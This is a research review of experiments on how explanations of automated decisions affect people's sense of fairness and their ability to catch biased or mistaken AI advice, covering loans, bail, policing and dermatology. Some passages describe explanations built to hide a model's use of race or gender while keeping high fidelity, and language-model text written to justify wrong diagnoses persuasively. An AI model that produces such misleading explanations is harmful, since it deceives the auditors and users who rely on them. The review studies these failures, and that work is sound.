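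*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation for automated refusals in Britain: feature-based, counterfactual, example-based, and one that gave statistics on people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

In an online experiment, 325 people read 12 cases about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts. Each person saw one style of explanation throughout, or no explanation. The style made little difference to whether people thought the process was fair or the outcome was deserved. In a second experiment, 65 people read about a person whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each with a different style of explanation. Here the style did matter, and the example-based explanation, which described the most similar past case, did worst, especially compared with the counterfactual one.

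Most applicants get one letter from one lender, so they are more like the people who saw a single style, and they may not realise that another explanation would have told them more. The result does not contradict Henning and Langenbach. The published tests appear to compare only the four styles with each other, so they don't show whether any explanation was better than none.

Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people as they read the cases, and some objected to the same reasons that others accepted. One participant understood why an insurer would refuse a young man its cheapest rate, because young men have more accidents. Another protested, "You don't choose where you're born, you don't choose your gender." The lender and the tribunal in the Finnish credit case disagreed in much the same way. People given a clear reason may understand which principle an organisation follows but still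 disagree about whether it is just.

The interviews included airline passengers whom an algorithm had removed from overbooked flights. Almost all participants thought these cases very unfair, so the researchers left them out of the online experiments. The online results therefore cover only decisions that people had some doubt about. Explanations may have less influence when people object more strongly.

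### Does the outcome matter more than the procedure?

All the people in these vignettes had been refused something. In practice, some applicants get what they want, and this may affect their opinion of a system more than how it works. Binns and colleagues summarise a research review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) as finding that people care more about procedure when the outcome is bad. For example, someone rejected for a promotion is probably more likely to ask how the company chose than the colleague who got it. Explanations should therefore matter most to people who are refused.

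Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested a version of this prediction on 929 people in Germany. Participants told a simulated AI what they wanted in four situations: a task at work, a working-time arrangement, an allotment garden and a kindergarten place. The AI granted two of the four wishes, chosen at random. Before learning the result, one group saw an empty screen, another saw a short list of the factors the AI considered, and a third saw a technical description with a neural network diagram and a table of other people's preferences.

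People who got what they wanted rated the AI as more trustworthy and were more willing to accept the decision and use the system. They also rated both the procedure and the outcome as fairer, although the AI worked the same way for everyone. The amount of information people received made no clear difference, even to those who didn't get what they wanted.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. For every rating, the data were more than 300 times as likely under the model without an effect of information. These ratios depend on which effect sizes the researchers assumed were plausible beforehand, and the default settings of their software are very broad. Broad assumptions favour the conclusion that there is no effect, so the ratios are weaker evidence than their size suggests, and it is safer to say that any effect was small.

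Reasons raised ratings by a point in the study of public agencies, but information had little effect here, most likely because participants learned something different. Esch and colleagues described the system in general terms, and nobody in the allocation experiment learned why their own wish had failed. Such a description is closer to quoting a rule, which also had only a modest effect in Henning and Langenbach's study. People who have lost may want a reason for their own case more than a description of the system.

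Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 students in 39 university courses who were waiting to learn which topic they would present or work on. The same algorithm assigned the topics in every course, but some lecturers said that an AI had assigned them and others said that they had done it themselves. In about half the courses, the lecturer also told the students that the process was fair.

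Neither statement had a noticeable effect. Average fairness ratings were between 3.66 and 3.79 out of 5 in all four groups. But students who were happier with their topic gave higher ratings for fairness and trust and felt less outrage. The researchers didn't control how happy students were with their topics and asked about it only afterwards, so some students may have disliked their topic because they thought the process was unfair, instead of the other way round. The allocation experiment avoids this problem because it assigned good and bad outcomes at random.

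These two experiments don't show that people ignore the quality of a procedure, because they varied only the outcome and the information, not how good the system was. Getting your wish is also some evidence that an allocation system works, since its purpose is to satisfy people's wishes. The inference is reasonable but weak, because one person's result is little evidence of how everyone else fared. It would be much worse in the Finnish case, where a woman who got credit could have concluded from her own success that the system was fair.

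Kizilcec (2016), one of two older studies that come closer to the problem of bad decisions, examined trust in a grading algorithm. According to Esch and colleagues' summary, when students got a lower grade than they expected, a detailed account of the algorithm did not remove their distrust. Henning and Langenbach cite the same study as evidence that long or complicated explanations can reduce trust. Evidently, not every explanation satisfies disappointed students. But a lower grade than expected may be correct, so their distrust does not show that they had recognised a mistake.

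Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) studied biased systems. Esch and colleagues cite such research as evidence that people can rate a system positively after a favourable outcome even when they know its process is biased. People who benefit from discrimination often have the least reason to complain. If a good outcome also makes the system seem fair to them, a company that surveys its successful customers will learn little about the customers it mistreats.

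But people respond to more than the outcome. Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice*, points to hundreds of studies in which people distinguished a fair decision from one they liked. The experiments on refusals support him. Henning and Langenbach's letters were all refusals, yet the fairness ratings differed by more than a point depending on the reason. Who delivers the news can matter too. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?* describes experiments in which people reacted more positively to good news from a human than from an algorithm.

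### A good reason or a consolation?

Accepting a loss calmly can be the right response. If a mother learns that every nursery near her home is full, she has good grounds to be less angry with the agency. Without that explanation, she might have wrongly suspected prejudice and stayed angry. People who get no acceptable explanation tend to assume the worst, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

The same defence applies to the factory workers. The company had lost its contracts, the president's pay was cut too, and the alternative was to dismiss people. The workers who got the brief explanation took the same pay cut for the same reason. They were treated with less respect, but apart from that, the full explanation may just have given their colleagues a more accurate picture.

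It is a bad sign if people are equally reassured by a reason that justifies what happened to them and one that does not, but feeling better after an explanation is not a bad sign in itself. Greenberg could not test this, because the reason was the same in both factories. Neither could Henning and Langenbach, because the case-specific reasons in their letters were all lawful and relevant.

A sentence referring to "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings by 0.35 points on average, about a third as much as the specific reasons did, although it gave participants nothing by which to judge the refusal. This reaction is defensible, since people who think that German agencies usually follow their rules may find it mildly reassuring to be told so, but an agency that had misapplied its rules could have written the same sentence.

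The most direct test is another online experiment by Tomaino and colleagues. After the visual perception test, participants unexpectedly had to answer more questions, which the researchers presented as extra work. One group got no explanation, another read a neutral one about the researchers' scientific aims, and a third read that the researchers had singled out certain participants to take further advantage of their labour without paying them more. Participants found the neutral reason more satisfying than the exploitative one, and preferred either one to no explanation.

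Participants distinguished between a good and a bad reason, which the bar-exam study could not establish. Yet they still rated an admission of exploitation higher than no explanation. This result has at least three possible interpretations. People may have rated the explanation rather than the treatment, since a reason can be clear and complete and still describe something disgraceful. They may have appreciated the honesty. Or the reason may have made them more willing to put up with the exploitation. Only the third interpretation would mean that the reason had consoled them for a wrong.

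The stakes were also low, since a few unpaid questions are a nuisance compared with losing access to credit because of gender and language, as the Finnish applicant did. The nearly unanimous objections to the airline cases suggest that people might react very differently to an openly unfair reason when they lose that much.

Measuring how people behave would help to decide between these interpretations. Suppose Greenberg had added a fourth factory, where the president admitted, politely and at length, that he was cutting pay only because he expected the workers to put up with it. If they had stolen at least as much as the workers who got the brief explanation, a high rating for clarity would have been harmless. If they had stolen less, his explanation would have calmed people who had good reason to be angry.

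## When does an explanation reveal discrimination, and when does it hide it?

Unlike the people whom researchers openly exploited, applicants and loan officers usually have to discover the problem themselves, because a lender doesn't announce that its model discriminates. They rely on whatever explanation they get, typically a list of the inputs that counted most. The bar-exam participants never got such a list, and none of them found the racial rule.

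The main argument for explanations is that people who see which inputs led to a decision can catch discrimination and correct it. If a chart shows that being a woman lowered an applicant's score, a loan officer can override the refusal and report the model. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) gave this argument some early support in *Explaining Models*. They showed more than 160 online workers explanations of a model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, and asked how fair they thought the model was. The explanations came in four styles, some local and some global, and different styles exposed different fairness problems.

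Local explanations, such as the outcomes of similar defendants, helped people notice that the model treated particular cases unequally, according to the summary in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024). Global explanations made people more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to think it fair. This makes sense because people can't tell from the general weight of each input that two nearly identical defendants got different predictions. They also need to see more than one pair of defendants to tell whether the model is harsher on a whole group.

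Dodge and colleagues measured opinions about fairness. People who use an AI's advice to make decisions also have to act on what they notice, which Goyal and colleagues found to be harder.

### A loan model that uses gender or a women's college

Goyal and colleagues asked 350 people in the United States to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. Everyone saw the applicant's profile and an AI prediction. Some also saw a bar chart showing how much each input counted for or against the applicant.

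The profiles came from real records of the lending site Prosper, with one invented detail. In one version, the researchers gave each applicant a gender, so that about 60% of the men but only 40% of the women had repaid on time. In the other, they gave each applicant a university, which could act as a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. They trained a model on each version, and both models learned to favour men. Participants first judged ten applicants. The AI predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, so it accepted women at two-thirds the rate of men.

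Comparing people who saw the bar charts with people who did not gives the effect of the explanations:

| Effect of adding explanations | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the AI was fair across genders (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Share of men accepted | −4 points (not significant) | 0 |
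| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

People noticed the bias when the chart listed gender, as the argument for explanations predicts, but not when it listed the university. But both versions of the chart led people to accept fewer women. Even participants who could see that the model counted gender against an applicant followed its predictions more closely than participants who saw only the predictions.

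The written comments give a likely reason. Without charts, participants judged universities by what they already knew, and one wrote that they had "never heard of Kenyon College". With charts, some adopted the model's assessment and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings. These participants seem to have read the chart, which described the model, as information about the applicant.

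Explanations also raised accuracy, by about four percentage points in the gender version and two in the university version. But the researchers had built a lower repayment rate for women into the data, so anyone who turned down more women was likely to score as more accurate. The Finnish credit company could also have defended its scoring of men as accurate.

People who trusted AI in general were more likely to think the university model was fair, and they favoured men more in their own decisions. Participants in every condition made fairer decisions than the AI alone, but the explanations led them to correct its bias less.

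### Telling people about the bias and the proxy

After the first ten cases, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate of men, and that this broke the "80% rule", a threshold that American guidelines use as evidence of discrimination. In the university version, about half the participants also saw which colleges were associated with women. The others got only a general warning about proxies, with ZIP codes and race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

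Among people who had no charts, learning only about the bias made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. Learning about both the bias and the colleges lowered the university model's fairness rating by 0.42 points, but people's decisions did not become significantly fairer.

The disclosures had more effect on people who also saw charts. In the university version, the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose by 0.10 after participants learned of the bias, and by 0.16 if they also learned about the colleges. In the gender version, women's acceptance rate rose by 8 percentage points, but the ratio did not rise significantly.

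Most of this improvement only reversed the harm the charts had done. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had both charts and disclosures with people who had neither. With both, the acceptance ratio was 0.01 higher in the gender version and 0.03 higher in the university version with full disclosure, and neither difference was significant. Yet the fairness rating was a full point lower in the gender version and about half a point lower in the university version. The combination made people much more aware of the bias without making their decisions measurably fairer.

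Some participants knew about the bias and accepted it. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to." Others could not remember which colleges were for women. A more basic difficulty is that the 65% figure describes a group, while participants judged one person at a time. A loan officer who knows that the model accepts too few women still does not know which of the rejected women would repay.

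The evidence on disclosure is weaker than the evidence on charts because every participant had learned of the bias before judging the second ten applicants, so there was no comparison group. Part of the change may be due to practice or to a wish to please the researchers, who had asked about fairness between men and women after the first ten cases.

### How an explanation can match every decision and name the wrong cause

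The chart in the university version was at least true, since that model did use the university, and a reader who knew the colleges could have seen what it meant. Discrimination is harder to spot when an explanation leaves out the input the model actually used. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that such an explanation can still predict the model's decisions correctly.

Many explanation tools build a simpler model that imitates the original, so their fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree. Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, x1 and x2, which always have the same value, and the lender is allowed to use only x1. The model approves an applicant if x2 is at least zero, but the explanation gives the rule as x1 being at least zero. The two rules agree in every case, so the explanation has perfect fidelity even though it hides the use of the prohibited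 input.

| Applicant | x1 (permitted) | x2 (prohibited) | What the model does (uses x2) | What the explanation predicts (uses x1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −1.2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | −0.4 | −0.4 | Refuse | Refuse |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | Approve | Approve |
| D | 1.1 | 1.1 | Approve | Approve |
| Invented test case | 0.5 | −0.5 | Refuse | Approve |

For the four real applicants, the explanation is right every time. The same would hold for any number of applicants, because x1 and x2 never differ:

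Fidelity = 1 − (share of cases where the two rules disagree) = 1 − 0 = 100%

But the explanation gives the wrong cause. The invented applicant in the last row shows this by separating the two inputs. The model rejects this applicant, while the explanation predicts approval. No such applicant exists in the data, so a fidelity score can't reveal the error. An auditor could find it by running the model on made-up applicants, but not from the records of past decisions alone.

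Even if the two rules treat every real applicant alike, the difference between them matters when the law or a moral principle forbids using x2 at all, because the model violates that prohibition and the explanation conceals the violation. It also matters if the two inputs would ever lead to different decisions, because the model will then follow x2. If a decision is unjust because of its effect on a group, a rule that openly used x1 would be just as bad, and the explanation misleads people by making the same effect look innocent.

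Real inputs rarely coincide perfectly, but Lakkaraju and Bastani show that they don't have to. If two rules disagree about a case, at least one of them must disagree with any third rule about that case. Disagreements can therefore only add up so far, which gives a limit:

Disagreement between the model and an explanation without prohibited inputs ≤ a + 2b + c

Here a is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model, b is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that uses only acceptable inputs, and c is the extra disagreement from excluding prohibited inputs when explaining that substitute. If a is 1%, b is 2% and c is 1%, the innocent-looking explanation disagrees with the model at most 6% of the time, so its fidelity is at least 94%. The most important term is b, which is small whenever other inputs, such as a ZIP code, reveal most of what the model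 learned from race.

Researchers have shown that deliberate fairwashing of this sort is possible, but the theorem applies whatever the developer intends. A developer who picks explanations by their fidelity alone may accidentally choose a harmless-looking stand-in over the true cause.

Another way to look for a hidden attribute is to check whom a reason applies to. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) counts a reason as proxy discrimination if it doesn't mention the protected attribute but all the real people it applies to share the same value of that attribute. In its example, the reasons for the decision on an applicant called Yahya never mention gender but apply only to men.

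This test would flag "attended a women's college" if every applicant from those colleges were a woman. It would miss the college default rate in the Earnest case, which allegedly harmed Black and Hispanic applicants more often but harmed some White applicants too. It would also flag too many reasons, because any reason detailed enough to fit only one person fits only one gender.

### What law students trusted

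Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether people are misled by such explanations. They recruited 47 law students, whom they describe as domain experts. Sixteen said they knew in depth how bail is decided, and the rest had at least some familiarity with the process. In a first survey, the students agreed most strongly that a model for bail decisions should not use race or gender. They most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates.

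The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring both jail terms and missed court dates. On data about defendants released on bail in the United States, it was 83% accurate at predicting who would flee or reoffend. The researchers randomly assigned each of 41 of the students to see either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, then asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

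| What the students saw | Race and gender listed | Jail terms and missed court dates listed | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four inputs | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted inputs | No | Yes | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the most flattering explanation as after seeing the actual rules. Differences in fidelity can't account for this, because all three explanations agreed with the model in 97% to 99% of test cases. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations described correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently did not prevent the difference in trust.

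The exact ratio means little with so few people. It is consistent with one of 11 students trusting the model after seeing its actual rules, and eight of nine after seeing the flattering explanation. If one more student who saw the rules had trusted the model, the ratio would have been 4.9. The difference itself is much more certain, because with those numbers, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand experiments.

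Nearly all the students rejected the model when they could see that it used race and gender, even if the explanation also listed the inputs they wanted. Their standard was sensible, but it failed because the information they applied it to was wrong.

Six other students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but letting people ask questions is a sound idea, because those who can ask about race directly don't depend on what a designer or software selected for a single explanation.

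### Identical advice with different words highlighted

The law students judged a model as a whole. The biography study by Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether people also respond to the listed inputs when they judge individual cases. Participants had to tell professors from teachers, with advice from an AI whose mistakes all followed gender stereotypes.

The researchers trained two models that had no words in common. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". Both models gave the same recommendations for the 14 biographies.

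Each participant worked with one model and saw its recommendations either with the most influential words highlighted or with no highlighting. The highlighting was accurate because the researchers used models simple enough to explain faithfully. All participants got the same recommendations, and only the reasons they were shown differed.

| | No highlighting | Job-related words | Gendered words |
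|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |
| Gender gap in teachers mistaken for professors | 19.0 points | Larger | Smaller |

Participants thought the AI was much less fair when they saw gendered words. They were asked about its procedure, and their view is reasonable because the model did rely on gendered words. But the ratings don't measure the fairness of the outcomes, which were equally stereotyped in both cases.

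People who saw gendered words overrode the AI more often than people who saw job-related words. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so a feeling of unfairness may not have caused the overrides. Some may have rated the AI unfair because they had disagreed with it so often.

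The additional overrides did not make people more accurate. Participants who saw gendered words corrected more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Neither kind of highlighting improved the ratio of useful to harmful overrides.

The gender gaps changed anyway, because people made different errors. The AI labelled six of the study's seven women as teachers, but three of those six were professors. Someone who accepts every recommendation judges four of the seven women correctly and mistakes three of the four women professors for teachers. Someone who becomes suspicious after seeing gendered words might override four of the "teacher" labels, two of them wrong and two of them right. This person also judges four of the seven women correctly, but mistakes one professor for a teacher and two teachers for professors. The AI mistook none of the men professors for teachers,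 so the gender gap in that error falls from 75 to 25 points.

In the experiment, seeing gendered words led people to override the label "teacher" for a woman whether or not the label was right. This narrowed the gaps between errors for men and women. Seeing job-related words made people less likely to question the label "professor" for a man, and the gaps grew. An employer who measured only the gaps would have concluded that highlighting gendered words made people better at catching biased mistakes, but people were no better at telling the AI's mistakes from its right answers.

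Whether the redirected errors are an improvement depends on how the labels are used. If a company advertises senior posts only to people it classifies as professors, overlooking women professors does serious harm, while wrongly including a few women teachers does little. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the total harm stays the same and men and women share it more evenly.

The design is limited because each participant saw either only gendered words or only job-related words. Real models tend to use a mixture, and people may react less strongly to a pronoun if most of the other highlighted words look relevant.

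### Why leaving out a protected attribute neither guarantees fairness nor is always required

The law students and the biography participants used the same rule of thumb, that a model is fair if it doesn't use race or gender. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness". Schoeffer and colleagues argue that it is a poor guide to whether outcomes are fair.

Ignoring gender is not enough, because other information can act as a proxy for it. In the study that introduced the biography collection, for example, such models made unequal errors even without pronouns and other explicit signs of gender.

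Using a protected attribute can also make predictions fairer. Suppose a group of defendants all have the same criminal record, and three-quarters of them are men. In this group, 50% of the men and 30% of the women reoffend. A tool that doesn't use gender will give everybody a risk of 45%, the group's average. That is slightly too low for the men and much too high for the women, some of whom may stay in jail because of it. A tool that uses gender can give the women the correct 30%. These numbers are invented, but Schoeffer and colleagues point to real cases in which including such attributes made women or Black people better off.

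In earlier research that Schoeffer and colleagues review, people who disliked the use of race or gender as inputs became more accepting when they learned that using these attributes made error rates more equal, or that ignoring them could hurt marginalised groups. They had apparently been relying on the list of inputs in place of information they lacked about outcomes.

The argument shows that a model can use gender and still produce fair outcomes, but not that every standard allows it to. The Finnish tribunal objected to judging a man by statistics about men, even if the statistics were right, and American lenders are not allowed to consider gender when they allocate loans. Under such rules, a model is unacceptable if gender is on the list, and it may be unacceptable even if gender isn't.

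A list of inputs can therefore give only part of the answer. To find out whether a model harms a group, people need to know how its decisions or errors differ between groups. Daish and colleagues' bias charts show this kind of information.

### Police predictions and the reasons behind them

Predictive policing systems, which forecast where crime will occur, show how an accurate and relevant reason can leave out the most important fact. In Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, the explanations listed factors such as past crime data, geography and socio-economic data. The paper cites earlier work in which such systems sent police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate. Police record more crime where they patrol more, and the new records then seem to justify further patrols. An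 explanation that cites past crime data is true, and it seems as relevant as "faculty" does for a professor, but it doesn't show an officer how those data were produced.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested explanations on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a place to patrol. They then saw the AI's choice, with a written explanation, a visual one, both or none, and made a final decision. The AI was right in four rounds.

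No format helped people follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. On average, the officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds and the lay people in three, so they would have done at least as well by always following the AI. Lay people found the visual and combined explanations more useful than no explanation, but their trust did not differ significantly between the formats. The officers trusted the AI more with the combined explanation (61 on a scale from −100 to 100) than with the other formats (41), but there were only about three officers per format, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

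The paper's title comes from a single comment, although it suggests that explanations failed to win over people who saw the system as biased. Most of the officers were not hostile. Before the experiment, the officers' trust in such systems averaged 7.2 out of 10. One officer who called police AI "fundamentally wrong" had initially rated their trust at 2 out of 10 and never received an explanation, so this opinion can't have been a reaction to one.

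The researchers didn't compare a biased system with a fair one either. They had to decide which location counted as correct, because nobody can know where all the crime in an area would have happened. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that an explanation's format makes little difference than that people can resist a biased system. Twelve of the lay participants reported going along with the AI when an explanation was hard to follow.

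### Spotting bias without understanding it

If lists of reasons are unreliable, it may be better to show people the differences between groups directly. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built FairAware, a dashboard that does this for an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard scores the algorithm's treatment of each group on four measures of fairness, including how often people in the group get a suggestion compared with the average, and how often a suggestion would change if a person's gender or another sensitive attribute were different.

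The 10,000 candidates were fictional, and the researchers had built in biases related to age, gender and language. They asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to choose an attribute and name the group that suffered the most bias. Forty-two of the 70 named the right group. Another 14 gave an unclear answer, usually the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"), and 14 were wrong. The employees did no better than the job seekers.

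People who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, and successful participants also tended to be younger. How well people understood the scores made no measurable difference. The researchers tested everyone on what the scores meant and how they combined, and the median result after using the dashboard was only 43%. People could find the worst-treated group by looking for the worst score, without knowing how the scores worked.

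Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their self-rated understanding of the dashboard correlated at 0.51 with their prior familiarity with fairness measures, but only at 0.26 with their test results. Seven people named a diagram of the links between attributes as the most helpful part, but only two of them used it for its intended task, finding what else might have contributed to a bias. A satisfied user of such a tool may therefore be able to report that something is wrong but not explain what.

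Even the 60% success rate needs some caution, because participants who chose gender could have guessed right half the time. They also knew from the task that there was a bias to find, and nobody used the dashboard on a fair algorithm, so we can't tell from the study how often people would see discrimination where there was none.

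## Do explanations help lay people and clinicians catch mistaken or biased AI advice?

A dashboard like FairAware can show that an algorithm mistreats a group, but a doctor or patient has to decide whether to believe a particular diagnosis. Medicine is a good field for studying such decisions because a biopsy or later test often shows whether the diagnosis was right, so researchers can check what people do when the AI is wrong.

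Early results from other fields were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions were no better than with the advice alone. In a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people made better decisions with explained advice than with no advice, but no better than with unexplained advice.

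Opposite effects can cancel out in an average like this. Explanations might help experts and mislead beginners, or help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong. Three later medical experiments tested these possibilities separately.

### A model that diagnosed pneumonia by age

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two patients without help and then six with an AI's predictions, as The Hospitalist reports. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from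 models the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or older.

About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a feature-based explanation that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. When the model was biased, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Explanations should expose this kind of error if they work as regulators hope. In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to let clinicians review a model's logic.

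Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased models was far larger than the benefit from the standard model, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost. This recovery was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have reversed more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

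These results differ from those of Bansal and colleagues in that accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps for both the standard and the biased models. If heatmaps had simply made clinicians more accepting of the AI's advice, accuracy would have risen with the standard model and fallen further with the biased ones. The heatmaps did not clearly mislead anyone, but they also didn't do what regulators want explanations to do, which is help clinicians catch bad advice.

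Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap can highlight the bones in an X-ray without showing which feature of them mattered. To catch the bias, a clinician had to work out that the bones looked thin, that thin bones suggest old age, and that the model was using age as a shortcut to predict pneumonia. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment had an easier task when their chart listed gender by name, and they did notice the bias. A written warning that the prediction depended on the patient's age might have helped the clinicians more, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

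### Lay people judging moles

Text is easier to read than a heatmap, and language models can now write a fluent reason for almost any diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared these written explanations with older kinds. They posted the study as a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it under a new title in August 2026. The main results didn't change; the preprint's accuracy figures match those given for the published version in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

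In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They had first read a short guide to the warning signs, such as an irregular border. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Each participant saw one of four versions of its advice:

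- the prediction and the AI's confidence in it
- the same with a heatmap
- the same with similar photographs that carried the predicted label
- the same with a few lines of text by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

An image classifier, not GPT-4V, chose "melanoma" or "mole". The researchers then told GPT-4V to explain that label to a lay person, even when the label was wrong. GPT-4V's explanations therefore always supported the classifier's answer but could not reveal how the classifier had reached it.

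The AI raised participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how the change depended on the explanation and on whether the AI was right, in percentage points:

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

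Every format that raised people's accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Because people had only two answers to choose from, these changes also show how much more often they accepted the AI's advice. The text therefore increased acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar amounts, as explanations had in Bansal and colleagues' study, and people got no better at telling right advice from wrong.

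Text still came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, and people react to each kind of advice as they did here, text and the bare prediction are equally good when

4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.58

If the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, lay people would do worse with the text explanation than with the prediction alone. This threshold is uncertain because the extra harm from the text when the AI was wrong was only just significant (p = 0.035), and the text's overall advantage over the prediction alone was not significant.

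Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, points out in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) that wrong advice hurt people more than right advice helped them. Part of this imbalance is arithmetic and would appear even if people treated good and bad advice in exactly the same way. Suppose a woman judges 70% of moles correctly on her own and adopts the AI's answer in a third of the cases where they disagree. When the AI is right, it can correct only the 30% she got wrong, so her accuracy rises by 10 points. When it is wrong, it can mislead her on the 70% she got right, so her accuracy falls by about 23 points.

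The quality of the text explanations seemed to matter little. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, people who read text gained 11.7 points more than those who saw heatmaps and 9.2 more than those who saw similar photographs. When the AI was wrong, text weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

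When the text misled people, it usually described features that were really there. In one case, the classifier labeled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the text said that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." A participant could have compared the halves in the photograph and found them different. But harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, and a person who had just read a list of warning signs couldn't know how much this one should count. Checking the explanation against the photograph could have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

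AI advice helped people raise fewer false alarms, but it didn't help them find more cancers. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by 0.5 points on melanomas, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Were the physicians really resistant to mistakes?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with help from a list of 445 conditions. The AI was right in about four in five cases. The physicians saw the same four kinds of advice as the lay people, but GPT-4V wrote its explanations for readers with basic knowledge of dermatology.

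Without AI advice, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the language-model text helped least (17.7 points). This order was the opposite of that among lay people, but the difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

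In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence." This account is plausible, but the data support the physicians' resistance less strongly than it suggests.

The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who first writes "eczema" and then switches to the AI's wrong suggestion of "psoriasis" has over-relied on the AI, but their accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. The lay people chose between two answers and started at about 70% accuracy, so when they switched to the AI's wrong answer, they nearly always gave up a right one.

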